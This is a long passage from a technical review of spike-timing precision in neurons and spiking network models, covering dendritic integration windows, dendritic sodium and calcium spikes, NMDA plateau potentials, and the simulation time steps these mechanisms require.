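In a computer model, researchers can change the timing of every spike without changing anything else. In *Task success in trained spiking neural network models*, Zhu, Smith and colleagues (2026) built networks of 240 excitatory and 60 inhibitory model neurons, with connection probabilities taken from mouse visual cortex. The networks received signals derived from videos of drifting dots. At every millisecond of a trial lasting about four seconds, they had to report whether all the dots or only 15% of them were moving together. One answer was labeled 1 and the other 0.

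After training, Zhu and colleagues shifted each spike at random by up to 5 ms in either direction and passed the altered spikes through each network's original output connections. The number of spikes stayed the same. Over 51,000 trials in 17 networks, the average loss, a measure of output error, rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

Shifting the spikes mainly affected trials with the label 1 throughout, where the loss rose from 0.5 to 0.86. A completely silent output would have a loss of 1, so the shifted spikes did little better than silence. Trials with the label 0 were less affected because the network only had to keep its output low. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the original spikes were timed to work together, which let many weak connections produce a strong output.

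The task did not require this precision. The correct answer changed at most once per trial, and the input spikes were random, with rates that stayed fixed for 68 ms at a time. Before the shifts, the excitatory neurons fired about 2.5 times as fast for label 1 as for label 0, and moving spikes by 5 ms hardly changes a rate measured over 100 ms. The shifted spikes therefore still contained enough information to tell the two kinds of motion apart. The network's output could no longer use that information, apparently because it added up the spikes in each millisecond separately. An output that averaged over 100 ms would probably have been much less sensitive to the shifts.

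The loss is also a poor measure of how often the networks were right. If the two labels were equally common, a constant output of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, slightly better than the trained networks, even though it would carry no information about the dots.

The experiment shows that a spiking network can come to depend on millisecond timing even when its task is slow, but not that brains do. Training relied on an algorithm that brains are unlikely to use and never included shifted spikes, so it didn't favor solutions that tolerate them. Cortical synapses often fail to transmit spikes, which may force the brain to learn more robust solutions. Saddler and McDermott avoided part of this problem by training a new network for each level of precision. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a non-spiking network, or even a simple decoder applied to the input signals, could have done the same task.

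They also describe a related study by Yu and colleagues, in which moving each spike independently reduced the networks' performance, but moving all of a neuron's spikes by the same amount reduced it more. The second change preserves the intervals within each neuron's spike train and disrupts only its alignment with other neurons, so those networks seem to have depended mainly on the relative timing of spikes in different neurons.

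### Moving spikes without changing their number

A similar test in a living animal would be much stronger evidence. *Probing neural codes with two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Adesnik and Abdeladim, 2021) describes how it might work. A hologram splits a laser beam into many spots, each aimed at a chosen neuron. Researchers would first find which cells in the visual cortex to stimulate, and how many spikes to evoke in each, to make a trained animal respond as if it had seen a particular stimulus. They would then change the timing of those spikes while keeping the number in each cell the same. If the animal performed equally well with every arrangement, its readout in that task would not depend on synchrony.

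Repeating the test with random shifts of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 ms would show how precisely the brain reads out spike timing, as well as whether it does. If performance was unchanged at 10 ms but fell at 20 ms, a model of that readout would need to preserve spike times to about 10 ms.

Holographic systems can stimulate enough neurons at once for a mouse to detect. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, found that mice could detect the activation of about 14 excitatory neurons in the barrel cortex, and that detection stopped improving at about 37. By 2021, holographic systems could stimulate tens to hundreds of neurons at once. They could also trigger spikes with less than 1 ms of jitter, although researchers had mostly measured this in brain slices, and the jitter may be larger in a living brain.

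Activating only the intended cells is harder. Adesnik and Abdeladim give the effective size of a spot of light as 5 to 10 µm across but 20 to 40 µm deep, so light aimed at one neuron can also activate another above or below it. Neighbouring neurons often respond to the same stimulus at different times, so activating them together would disrupt the timing that the experiment is meant to control.

In a more natural version, researchers would record the spikes that a real stimulus evokes and replay them with altered times. The usual method of imaging many neurons tracks calcium, which changes too slowly to reveal spike times to the millisecond. Voltage imaging is fast enough, but in 2021 it covered only very small areas. Shifting spikes while the animal views a real stimulus is harder still, because the researchers would have to suppress each natural spike as well as add a new one. They can't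 predict when a spike will come, so they would have to illuminate the cell continuously, which limits how many cells they can control before the laser heats the tissue.

Researchers can instead interfere with the circuits that keep spikes precise. Panzeri and colleagues describe work by Vecchia and colleagues, who used light to control deep excitatory cells in the somatosensory cortex. Through inhibitory neurons, these cells control how precisely the area encodes whisker movements, and their activity also affected how quickly the animals responded in a texture task. But changing the activity of a whole class of cells may affect more than spike timing, so the change in response speed could have another cause.

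In a 2026 review, Panzeri and colleagues still describe most of the evidence linking spike timing to behaviour as observational. Even a clean experiment would need repeating across tasks, because an animal that can still tell sandpaper from glass when its spike times are shifted by 10 ms might not be able to tell two grades of sandpaper apart with the same shifts.

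## How long dendrites combine inputs

Whether two inputs that reach a dendrite 5 ms apart count as arriving together depends on how long the effect of the first one lasts. Within a single neuron, this can range from about a millisecond to tens of milliseconds, because charge takes time to travel along a dendrite, background activity changes how fast the membrane leaks, and some branches produce spikes of their own. London and colleagues left these dendritic spikes out of their argument against precise timing in the cortex.

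### A brief input on a long branch

The leaky-membrane equation treats a neuron as a single point, but in a dendrite charge also flows along the branch. Let v(x, t) be the voltage above rest at distance x along a uniform branch. The cable equation is

τ ∂v/∂t = λ² ∂²v/∂x² − v + r i(x, t)

The voltage at each point changes with the charge that flows in from neighbouring points, plus the synaptic input, minus the charge that leaks out. Here i is the input current per unit length and r is the resistance of the membrane around a unit length of dendrite. The length constant λ is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37% of its starting value.

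*Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* (Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses round values of 200 µm for λ and 20 ms for τ. Suppose a very brief pulse of current enters a long branch with those values. Between 1 and 4 ms after the pulse, the voltage at the input site falls by 57%. Leak alone would lower it by only 14%, so most of the drop comes from charge spreading along the branch. At a point 100 µm away, the voltage peaks after 2.1 ms and stays above half its peak for about 9 ms. The voltage change therefore becomes later and broader as it spreads toward the cell body.

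Dendrites slow their inputs more in some cells than in others. *Dendritic patch-clamp recordings from cerebellar granule cells demonstrate electrotonic compactness* reports no significant difference between dendrite and cell body in these very small neurons. The voltage took 1.04 ms to rise from 20% to 80% of its peak at both places, and decayed with a time constant of 1.8 ms in the dendrite and 1.9 ms in the cell body. *Passive Synaptic Normalization and Input Synchrony-Dependent Amplification of Cortical Feedback* also found the same rise and decay times at both places in thalamic neurons. But *Fast Recruitment of Recurrent Inhibition in the Cat Visual Cortex* found that responses in simulated cells from the cat visual cortex were smaller and slower at the cell body than at the synapse.

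Dendrite length alone is a poor predictor of how quickly responses reach the cell body, because λ and τ also differ between cells. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 mm for pyramidal cells in the upper layers of human cortex, about twice the 5.5 mm in rodents. But in the models that Oláh and colleagues fitted to real cells, responses reached the cell body sooner in human neurons than in rat neurons.

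### Background activity and the time constant

Most of these figures come from slices, where few synapses are active. In a working brain, thousands of synapses keep opening channels, and every open channel adds to the membrane's conductance g, which is the inverse of its resistance. The time constant is then

τ = C/g

Oláh and colleagues measured a τ of about 12 ms in human cells. If background synapses add three times as much conductance as the resting leak, g rises fourfold and τ falls to 3 ms. In the earlier example, a second 6 mV volley had to arrive within 8.3 ms of the first to fire the cell. With τ at 3 ms, it has to arrive within 2.1 ms, if each volley still raises the voltage by 6 mV.

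Responses to dendritic inputs speed up less than that. A fourfold rise in conductance reduces τ in the branch above from 20 to 5 ms and λ from 200 to 100 µm. At 100 µm from the input, the response then peaks after 1.5 ms instead of 2.1 ms, its peak is 23% lower, and it stays above half its peak for 4.3 ms instead of 9 ms. The duration only halves, even though τ falls to a quarter, because the leak doesn't affect how fast charge spreads along the branch.

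How much conductance rises in a living cortex is less certain. *Membrane Properties and the Balance between Excitation and Inhibition Control Gamma-Frequency Oscillations* cites recordings in which background activity lowered both the resistance and the time constant by 50 to 80%, implying a two- to fivefold rise in conductance. This would shorten a τ of 12 ms to between 2.4 and 6 ms. In *Probing multiplexed basal dendritic computations using two-photon 3D holographic uncaging*, Xiao, Yadav and Jayant (2024) imitated waking conditions in slices of mouse cortex by adding a fluctuating artificial conductance. This lowered the average resistance only from 94 to 67 MΩ, a value they matched to recordings from awake mice. By the same calculation, τ would fall only to 8.6 ms.

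*Differences in the Electrophysiological Properties of Mouse Somatosensory Layer 2/3 Neurons* reports that cells in the living brain differed from cells in slices in more than conductance. Their spikes had a different shape, and they responded differently to input. Raising the conductance of slice cells to the level seen in living mice at rest did not reproduce these properties, so a slice experiment with added conductance only partly imitates a living cortex.

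### Integrators and coincidence detectors

The length of the integration window helps determine whether a cortical neuron averages its inputs or detects coincidences, the question on which Softky disagreed with Shadlen and Newsome. According to *Intense Synaptic Activity Enhances Temporal Resolution in Spinal Motoneurons*, König, Engel and Singer proposed in 1996 that a neuron is a coincidence detector if its integration time is short compared with the average interval between its own spikes, and a temporal integrator if it is long.

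On this definition, whether a neuron is a coincidence detector or an integrator depends on its firing rate as well as its membrane. If we take τ as the integration time, a cell with a τ of 12 ms is a coincidence detector at 5 spikes per second, when its intervals average 200 ms, and an integrator at 200 spikes per second, when they average 5 ms. Shadlen and Newsome's balanced model neuron is almost exactly on the boundary, since its time constant is 20 ms and its rate of about 50 spikes per second gives an average interval of about 20 ms.

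One cell can also fire in both ways at the same rate. Suppose its threshold is 9 mV above rest and each input spike adds 1 mV. Nine simultaneous spikes are enough to fire it. A steady stream is also enough if it raises the average voltage by 9 mV. The average rise is the rate of input times the size of each input times τ, so a τ of 12 ms requires 750 input spikes per second. If background activity shortens τ to 3 ms, the steady stream must reach 3,000 per second, but nine simultaneous spikes still suffice. The cell can still integrate, but synchronous input has become relatively more effective.

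By rough estimates, both routes are possible in a real cortical neuron. A pyramidal cell in the upper layers of the mouse cortex receives about 8,000 excitatory synapses. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, as Carlsmith estimates, the cell gets 800 to 8,000 input spikes per second. Inhibition and weak synapses would raise the number of input spikes required.

Other properties also shift the balance between integration and coincidence detection. *Subthreshold membrane currents confer distinct tuning properties* explains that some neurons respond mainly or only to certain kinds of input because of their own voltage-dependent currents, whatever the pattern of arriving spikes. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* treats integration and coincidence detection as two ends of a continuum, and suggests that adapting to a repeated stimulus can move a neuron along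 that continuum. The same review gives integration intervals of a few milliseconds for cells in layer 4 of the barrel cortex, the layer that receives most of the input from the thalamus. In the auditory brainstem, *An anatomical and physiological basis for flexible coincidence detection* found that inhibition of the dendrites can change the size and timing of inputs before they meet in the cell body.

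A neuron can be a coincidence detector without being part of a code that depends on precise spike timing. The spinal motor neurons in *Intense Synaptic Activity Enhances Temporal Resolution in Spinal Motoneurons* all met König, Engel and Singer's definition of a coincidence detector during movement, with integration times about a tenth as long as the average interval between their spikes. But they drive muscle fibres, which respond slowly, so the exact timing of their spikes makes little difference to how smoothly the muscle contracts.

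### Single and combined inputs in living mice

In *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an input reaches the cell body in the cortex of living mice. They used a fluorescent voltage sensor to image dendritic spines, the small bulbs that carry most excitatory synapses, and recorded from the cell body with an electrode. When they used light to activate a few axons near a dendrite, the voltage rose by an average of 7.9 mV in the spines that responded, but by only 0.37 mV in the cell body. When they used electrical stimulation to activate many synapses at once, the voltage rose more in the cell body (13.3 mV) than in the average responding spine (5.0 mV).

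They conclude that inputs must coincide to have much effect. The contrast between isolated and coincident inputs is convincing, but some of the supporting figures are less so. In the analysis of spontaneous activity, they selected spine events that occurred while the cell body was at rest, which tends to leave out events that reached it. They also report that isolated inputs faded more than cable theory predicts, but they based that prediction on a simple exponential fall with distance. Under the full cable equation, brief signals fade faster than steady ones.

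The loss may also occur in brain slices. Acker, Hoyos and Loew (2016), in *EPSPs Measured in Proximal Dendritic Spines of Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, recorded an average of 13 mV in spines near the cell body in slices, and a typical single-spine input in Xiao and colleagues' slices produced about 0.5 mV at the cell body. These measurements come from different experiments, but their ratio is about 26, compared with 21 in the living mice.

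Cornejo and colleagues also did not measure how close together in time inputs must arrive. Their camera took a frame about every 3 ms, and nearly all the mice were anaesthetised. A small effect per input is compatible with integration, because 20 inputs of 0.4 mV add up to 8 mV if the membrane holds the charge long enough.

A neuron can't easily get a dependable answer by integrating a few badly timed inputs. In *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter*, Burger, Rule and O'Leary (2026) simulated a neuron that received input spikes with random timing errors. With a jitter of 10 ms, the neuron needed hundreds of inputs to keep the summed voltage from varying much between trials, and more inputs helped only if their errors were independent. Longer-lasting dendritic events, such as NMDA plateaus, made the sum far less sensitive to the jitter.

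### Fast sodium spikes

Dendrites contain some of the same sodium channels that produce spikes in the axon. If enough inputs arrive close together on a short stretch of branch, the channels can open in a chain reaction and produce a local spike that lasts about a millisecond. In the outer branches of hippocampal pyramidal cells, a local spike requires about 50 inputs spread over 100 µm within 3 ms.

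Such spikes can make the timing of a neuron's output more precise. Ariav, Polsky and Schiller reported in 2003 that inputs scattered over the basal dendrites, the short branches around the base of the cell body, produced output spikes whose timing varied by several milliseconds. When the inputs were grouped closely on one branch, they set off a fast local spike, and the output's jitter fell below 1 ms and stayed there over a wide range of input strengths and background noise levels.

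Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect in layer 5 of the mouse cortex, which contains the largest pyramidal cells. They used holographic light to release glutamate at chosen spines. Some clusters of spines produced a sodium spike followed by a slower NMDA response, and others produced only the slow response. When they activated four clusters together, the output had an average jitter of 2.1 ms if at least one cluster produced a sodium spike and 5.5 ms if none did. Additional sodium spikes did not significantly change the jitter.

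The precision of the output depended on how steeply the voltage rose, not on the size of the sodium spike. A maximum slope of about 2 mV per millisecond was enough for a precise output. This fits the slope account of jitter. The artificial background in these experiments made the voltage fluctuate by about 2.5 mV, and dividing that by the slope gives a jitter of 1.2 ms. Clusters with sodium spikes kept their advantage under this background.

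It is less clear how often this happens in normal brain activity. *Dendritic Na+ spikes enable cortical input to drive action potential output* describes a continuum in how effectively dendritic sodium spikes make cells fire. In the CA2 region of the hippocampus, these spikes travel to the cell body and are necessary for distant inputs to fire the cell. In the neighbouring CA1 region and in layer 5 of the cortex, they usually fail before reaching the cell body and only weakly trigger firing.

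Wong-Campos and colleagues looked for brief events confined to one dendritic branch by imaging the voltage in several dendrites and the cell body of the same neuron in mice. The cells were in layer 2/3 of the barrel cortex, just below the surface. These events occurred 3.25 times a minute in awake mice and 0.67 times under anaesthesia, and none set off a spike at the cell body. Ordinary spikes occurred 77 times a minute in the awake mice. Below threshold, the voltages of branches more than 300 µm apart had a correlation of 0.50 in awake mice, where measurement noise would have limited even identical signals to about 0.85. They attribute the correlation mainly to shared input.

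In freely moving rats, by contrast, Moore, Ravassard and colleagues reported several times as many spikes in dendrites as in cell bodies, in *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats*. They recorded with fine wires, probably from the outermost dendrites, and did not image the cells. The mice were sitting quietly, so behaviour could also explain part of the difference. Neither study tested the basal dendrites of layer 5, where Xiao and colleagues found their effect. Cortical and hippocampal cells can thus produce sub-millisecond output from dendritic spikes, but the best direct evidence from awake animals suggests that cells in the upper cortex seldom do so when the animal is at rest.

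### The order of inputs along a branch

A dendrite can respond to the order of its inputs as well as to whether they coincide. In *Dendritic discrimination of temporal input sequences in cortical neurons*, Branco, Clark and Häusser (2010) released glutamate at one spine after another along single branches of pyramidal cells. The response depended on the direction and speed of the sequence. It was larger when the sequence ran from the tip of the branch towards the cell body than when it ran outwards.

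Passive delays already favour the inward direction. In the branch with a λ of 200 µm and a τ of 20 ms, the average arrival time of the charge increases by τ/(2λ) per micrometre, or 1 ms for every 20 µm. This average is later than the peak because of the long tail. Suppose eight synapses are 20 µm apart and receive spikes at 1 ms intervals. If the spikes run inwards, each later input travels a shorter distance, and all eight have the same average arrival time. If they run outwards, the average arrival times are spread over 14 ms. An inward sequence that is much faster or slower loses some of this advantage.

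In the experiments, NMDA receptors increased the difference. A given current produces a larger voltage near the thin tip of a branch than near its thick base, and NMDA receptors pass more current when the local voltage is already high. An inward sequence therefore starts at the tip, where it can most easily activate these receptors. NMDA currents last tens of milliseconds, so they can also link inputs that arrive too far apart in time for the passive effect to combine.

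Branco and colleagues concluded that the cell could tell input patterns apart, whether the inputs were on one branch or scattered randomly over many. But *History-Dependent Excitability as a Single-Cell Substrate of Transient Memory for Information Discrimination* points out that this selectivity is a consistent preference for inward sequences. A neuron would need another mechanism to recognise an arbitrary order. *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* proposes a learning rule that could teach a branch to prefer outward sequences, but shows this only in a model.

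Xiao and colleagues measured more directly how order affects spike timing. They activated four clusters of spines at 3 ms intervals and varied the position in the sequence of the cluster that produced a sodium spike. The cell's first spike came a median of 3.8 ms after the start of the sequence when that cluster was first, and 6.6, 8.2 and 9.5 ms when it was second, third and fourth. Changing the position of a cluster that didn't produce a sodium spike had no consistent effect. A model that counted all four inputs in a single 10 ms bin would lose their order, so it couldn't reproduce this shift of nearly 6 ms in the output.

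### Joining two ends of a cell

A layer 5 pyramidal cell has a long apical dendrite that reaches to the surface of the cortex, where it receives input from distant areas. That input weakens a lot before it reaches the cell body. It can have a much larger effect if it sets off a calcium spike, a slow spike in the upper dendrite that usually makes the cell body fire a burst.

A spike from the cell body travels back up into the dendrites as well as down the axon, and the extra voltage helps distant input reach the threshold for a calcium spike. Larkum and colleagues discovered this effect in brain slices in 1999. According to *Modeling the calcium spike as a threshold triggered fixed waveform*, the cell-body spike and the distant input had to occur within 20 to 30 ms of each other, and the best timing halved the current needed at the top of the cell. *Effects of Calcium Spikes in the Layer 5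 Pyramidal Neuron* describes another route, in which three or more spikes in rapid succession trigger a calcium spike without any distant input.

Ledergerber and Larkum (2012), in *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes*, compared pyramidal cells from several layers of rat cortex. They placed one electrode in the cell body and another in the apical dendrite, and varied the interval between a spike in the cell body and the dendritic input from −20 to 40 ms. In layer 5, a well-timed spike lowered the current needed to trigger a dendritic spike by 41%, from an average of about 2,000 pA to 1,140 pA. The average fell by about 25% in layer 2/3 and 35% in layer 6. The time window was also narrower in those layers, so their cells need more precise timing to benefit. Only in layer 5 did the spike still lower the required current when the input came slightly before it.

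These windows may be less stable in an awake animal. Wong-Campos and colleagues found that a spike took about 1.5 ms to reach a point 50 µm up the dendrite and 4 ms to reach one at 280 µm, much as in slices. But the spike's size there depended on the cell's recent activity. When they used light to make cells fire steadily, the first spike was half as large in the outer dendrites as spikes that came 200 to 450 ms later. Spikes 50 to 100 ms after firing began were the largest. A single spike after a quiet period may therefore help distant input much less than a spike in an accelerating burst. These were layer 2/3 cells, and nobody has mapped the layer 5 window in the same way in an awake animal.

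The review *Local processors* describes a calcium spike in human cortical dendrites that can compute exclusive-or, meaning that a branch responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. If such spikes are common, human branches could sometimes respond less to coincident inputs than to a single input, and a time window measured in rats would be a poor guide to how they combine inputs.

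### The windows compared

The table shows how precisely a model would have to preserve the arrival times of inputs, using a fifth of each window as a rough tolerance. For a leaky membrane, moving an input by a fifth of the time constant changes its remaining voltage by about a fifth. For a window with definite edges, an error of that size changes the outcome only when the inputs fall near an edge. Where the order of inputs matters, the intervals between them set the limit instead.

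| Mechanism | Duration | Preparation | Input resolution implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky membrane at rest | Time constant of 12 ms | Human cortical cells in slices | About 2 ms |
| Leaky membrane with background activity | Time constant of 2.4 to 8.6 ms, calculated from the 12 ms above | Resistance changes recorded in living cortex or imitated in mouse slices | 0.5 to 2 ms |
| Very small cell with little dendritic delay | Decay of 1.8 to 1.9 ms | Cerebellar granule cells | About 0.4 ms |
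| Sodium spike in a dendrite | Inputs within about 3 ms | Hippocampal pyramidal cells | About 0.6 ms |
| Order of clustered inputs | 3 ms between clusters, 9 ms in all | Mouse layer 5 cells in slices | 3 ms or finer |
| Calcium spike from a returning spike and distant input | 20 to 30 ms | Rat layer 5 cells in slices | 4 to 6 ms |

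## NMDA plateau potentials and how long they last

An NMDA plateau can hold one branch of a dendrite at a high voltage for hundreds of milliseconds, roughly ten times as long as the window for triggering a calcium spike in layer 5 cells. The inputs that start a plateau may still need to be precisely timed, so its long duration alone doesn't justify using a coarse time step to simulate the branch.

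### How a plateau starts and ends

When several neighbouring synapses release glutamate, it binds to both AMPA and NMDA receptors. The AMPA channels open at once and begin to depolarise the branch. The NMDA channels pass little current at first, because magnesium ions block most of them at the resting voltage. As the voltage rises, the ions leave, positive charge flows in through the NMDA channels, and the voltage rises further, which unblocks more channels.

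A standard formula, due to Jahr and Stevens, gives the share of these channels that are free of magnesium. With 1 mM of magnesium outside the cell and the voltage sensitivity that Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, gave a simulated pyramidal cell, the formula is

B(V) = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.08V)/3.57]

Here V is the membrane voltage in millivolts, not the distance from rest. The inward current is proportional to B(V) times how far V is below 0 mV, which is approximately where the current reverses.

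| Voltage | Share of channels unblocked | Current relative to −70 mV |
|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 1.3% | 1 |
| −40 mV | 13% | 5.6 |
| −20 mV | 42% | 9.2 |
| −10 mV | 62% | 6.8 |

As the voltage rises from −70 to −20 mV, the current through NMDA channels grows ninefold, whereas the current through an ordinary channel with the same reversal voltage would fall by about 70%. A large enough depolarisation therefore increases the NMDA current, which depolarises the membrane further. Above −20 mV the current shrinks again, which limits how high the voltage can go.

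In *Local glutamate-mediated dendritic plateau potentials change the state*, Gao, Graham and colleagues applied 5 ms pulses of glutamate to single dendrites of layer 5 cells in slices of rat cortex, raising the dose in equal steps. Small doses produced brief responses. At a certain dose the response jumped to a plateau, and larger doses made the plateau longer but not higher.

The plateau lasts as long as the inward current matches the charge leaking out. As glutamate leaves the receptors, fewer channels stay open, until the leak exceeds the inward current. The voltage then falls, magnesium blocks the channels again, and the plateau ends abruptly.

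A rough calculation shows what sets the duration. Suppose the NMDA conductance starts at g₀ and decays with time constant τ, and the plateau fails when the conductance reaches a critical value g_c. Then

duration = τ ln(g₀/g_c)

Beniaguev and colleagues used a decay time constant (τ) of 70 ms, at which doubling the initial conductance lengthens the plateau by only 49 ms. A 200 ms plateau would need an initial conductance 17 times the critical value, and a 500 ms plateau more than 1,200 times. A single activation followed by decay is therefore a poor explanation for the longest plateaus.

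Lingering glutamate is a better explanation for how long the plateau lasts. In *Spiny neurons of amygdala, striatum, and cortex use dendritic plateau potentials*, Oikonomou, Singh and colleagues (2014) explain that repeated input can release so much glutamate that it spills out of the synapses and reaches NMDA receptors outside them. The branch stays depolarised while this surplus remains. Voltage-gated channels in the dendrite can also prolong the plateau. In *Spatiotemporally graded NMDA spike/plateau potentials in basal dendrites of neocortical pyramidal neurons*, Major, Polsky and colleagues (2008) found that both extra depolarisation and extra glutamate lengthened the plateau.

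### Measured durations

Researchers often call the shorter events NMDA spikes and the longer ones plateaus. Oikonomou and colleagues put NMDA spikes at 15 to 50 ms and plateaus above 100 ms, but the boundary isn't sharp. Schiller, Major and colleagues (2000), in *NMDA spikes in basal dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons*, reported a duration between 50 and 100 ms. They measured it at the cell body, after the dendrite had smoothed the signal, so the event in the branch may have been shorter. *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation as Cellular Bases for Dynamic Range Compression* compared both kinds of event in the same type of cell by changing only the number of electrical shocks to the incoming axons.

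| Event | Preparation | Stimulus | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMDA spike | Spiny neurons in slices | Usually one or two shocks | 15 to 50 ms | Oikonomou and colleagues |
| NMDA spike | Cortical pyramidal cells in slices | Neighbouring inputs to a basal dendrite, activated together | 64 ± 20 ms | Schiller and colleagues |
| Plateau | Layer 5 pyramidal cells in slices | Five shocks, 20 ms apart | 260 ± 27 ms | *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation* |
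| Plateau | Layer 5 pyramidal cells in rat slices | One 5 ms pulse of glutamate | 200 to 500 ms | Gao and colleagues |

The stimulus clearly matters, since two shocks produced an NMDA spike in 19 of 20 dendrites but five shocks produced a plateau in only 7 of 19. Flooding a patch of dendrite with glutamate from a pipette may therefore make long plateaus look more common than they are. The Gao and Oikonomou studies came from the same laboratory, so their similar ranges do not independently confirm each other.

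Durations in living animals are less certain. Gao and colleagues cite six reports of plateaus in vivo, including one from 2014 by Gambino and colleagues. *Dendritic plateau potentials can process spike sequences across multiple time-scales* (2023) gives a range of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which is too wide to choose a single value for a model. Inhibition, which is often weak or absent in slice experiments, probably accounts for some of this variation. In a detailed simulation by Burger and colleagues, plateaus shortened steadily as inhibitory conductance increased, and stopped occurring when the inhibitory conductance roughly equaled the NMDA conductance.

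Oikonomou and colleagues suggest that plateaus also explain UP states, periods of several hundred milliseconds when a cortical cell's voltage sits about 20 mV above its usual level. Plateaus and UP states are similar in size and duration. But UP states involve whole networks, and Oikonomou and colleagues accept that the network activity might cause the plateaus rather than result from them. The length of an UP state is therefore weak evidence for how long a branch can stay depolarised on its own.

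Shai, Koch and Anastassiou (2014) point out in *Spike-timing control by dendritic plateau potentials in the presence of synaptic barrages* that calcium currents can also produce plateaus. Like calcium spikes, these plateaus depend on voltage-gated calcium channels, whereas an NMDA plateau needs glutamate on its receptors and so stays close to the active synapses. *Synaptic integration in tuft dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (2009) reported NMDA spikes in fine outer branches that could not start calcium spikes. The two kinds of plateau are easy to confuse in a living brain because calcium also enters during an NMDA plateau and can fill the whole branch, so a calcium signal alone does not identify which kind occurred.

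### A long hold with a brief trigger

A plateau lets a neuron combine inputs that would otherwise be too far apart in time to add up. In a membrane with a time constant of 10 ms, less than 1% of an input's effect remains after 50 ms. Burger and colleagues simulated a layer 5 cell and released glutamate on three branches, one after another, at 50 ms intervals. Each release started an NMDA spike, and the three spikes lasted long enough to add up at the cell body and make the cell fire.

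They then built a network in which each dendrite stays depolarised for a fixed time after its voltage reaches threshold. The network sorted points into three classes, with each point represented by which of 13 input neurons fired. Its accuracy held up even when the jitter of the input spikes was ten times the membrane time constant. Without plateaus, accuracy fell steeply once the jitter was much larger than the time constant.

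However, the model treats each group of synchronous inputs to a branch as a single input, so it shows that a neuron can tolerate jitter between branches, but not that a plateau can still start when the synapses on one branch fire at scattered times.

It is uncertain how close together in time those synapses must be activated. *Dendritic plateau potentials can process spike sequences across multiple time-scales* cites estimates of 4 to 20 input spikes, or as many as 50, within 1 to 4 ms. Some of the work behind that range concerns fast sodium spikes in hippocampal dendrites, which may need tighter timing than NMDA spikes do. In the slice experiments, shocks 20 ms apart worked together because glutamate from the first was still bound to the receptors when the second arrived. But each shock makes many axons fire almost at once, so the evidence fits a trigger made of brief volleys whose effects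 can build up over tens of milliseconds.

A plateau can also make timing more important for the rest of the cell. Gao and colleagues found that the membrane time constant at the cell body became shorter during a plateau. Their model had predicted this change but got its size wrong. Inputs on other branches then produced smaller but faster responses, starting from a voltage closer to threshold, so the cell was easier to fire for a few hundred milliseconds. A simulation that took longer time steps during a plateau would therefore lose precision while the membrane was responding faster.

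### Recognising a slow sequence

Many useful spike sequences last far longer than a membrane time constant. As a rat runs along a path, neurons called place cells fire one after another, each at a particular location. The order indicates the route, and the intervals depend on the rat's speed. *Dendritic plateau potentials can process spike sequences across multiple time-scales* proposes that a single neuron could recognise the order by passing plateaus along its dendrite.

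The model divides the dendrite into segments. An outermost segment starts a plateau when enough of its synapses receive spikes together. A segment nearer the cell body also needs a neighbouring segment further out to be already in a plateau. The cell body follows a similar rule but produces an ordinary spike.

Suppose group A of input neurons connects to the outer segment, B to the middle segment and C to the cell body, and each plateau lasts 100 ms. The neuron fires if A, B and C fire at 0, 80 and 160 ms, and also if they fire at 0, 20 and 40 ms. It does not fire if B fires well before A, or if B fires 120 ms after A, because the first plateau has ended by then. Each segment can add another 100 ms of memory, and inhibition can end the sequence of plateaus early.

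In this model, how long the neuron holds the sequence depends on the plateau, while how finely it resolves the order depends on the brief synaptic responses. If a response lasts 5 ms and B arrives 3 ms before A, B's response is still present when A's plateau begins, so the neuron accepts the wrong order. When the inputs are further apart, it can tell A then B from B then A.

Networks of these neurons solved difficult sequence-detection tasks, so the mechanism works in principle. But in the model, every plateau lasts the same amount of time unless inhibition stops it. In the slice experiments, plateaus lasted longer with more glutamate, so a real neuron's tolerance for delay would vary with the strength of the previous volley.

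*Recognition of auditory objects from continuous and ultra-sparse spike streams* (2026) deals with a similar variation in a detector built on Loihi, a research chip for simulating spiking neurons. The detector responds to the start of a syllable followed by its end. Spikes that mark the start raise the voltage of a simulated dendrite, and the cell can fire only while that voltage stays above a threshold. As in the earlier calculation, the time above threshold grows with the logarithm of the input. With the detector's time constant of 50 ms, doubling the number of simultaneous spikes keeps the dendrite active 35 ms longer. A longer time constant would increase this difference.

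### A 100 ms plateau in steps of 1 ms and 10 ms

Once a plateau has started, simulating it takes little computation. If it lasts 100 ms, a clock-driven simulation updates it 100 times with 1 ms steps and 10 times with 10 ms steps. An event-driven simulation can store the time at which the plateau is due to end and do nothing more until then unless inhibition arrives. The sequence-detection model runs on an event-driven simulator. All of these methods can preserve the memory, provided the program carries the plateau's state from one update to the next instead of handling each interval separately.

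Starting the plateau is harder. Suppose a branch needs ten input spikes within 4 ms, and consider three cases:

- Ten spikes arrive between 2 and 4 ms. The plateau should start.
- Ten spikes arrive 1 ms apart, from 0 to 9 ms. No 4 ms stretch contains more than five, so the plateau should not start.
- Ten spikes arrive between 9 and 11 ms, half of them before 10 ms and half after. The plateau should start.

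A program that counts spikes in 10 ms steps finds ten in a single step in both of the first two cases, so it must start a plateau in both or in neither. In the third case it finds five spikes in each of two steps and misses a plateau that should have occurred. If volleys of exactly ten spikes last 2 ms and start at random times, 20% of them will straddle a boundary between steps.

With 1 ms steps, the program can add up the four most recent counts and get all three cases right. It can still miss a volley that lasts between 3 and 4 ms, because the volley may span five steps, but it never classifies the scattered spikes as a volley.

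Missing the threshold is a larger error than starting the plateau slightly late. If the program starts a 100 ms plateau 5 ms late, it misplaces 5% of the event at the beginning and another 5% at the end. If it fails to start the plateau, the whole 100 ms is missing, and any later input that depended on it may fail as well.

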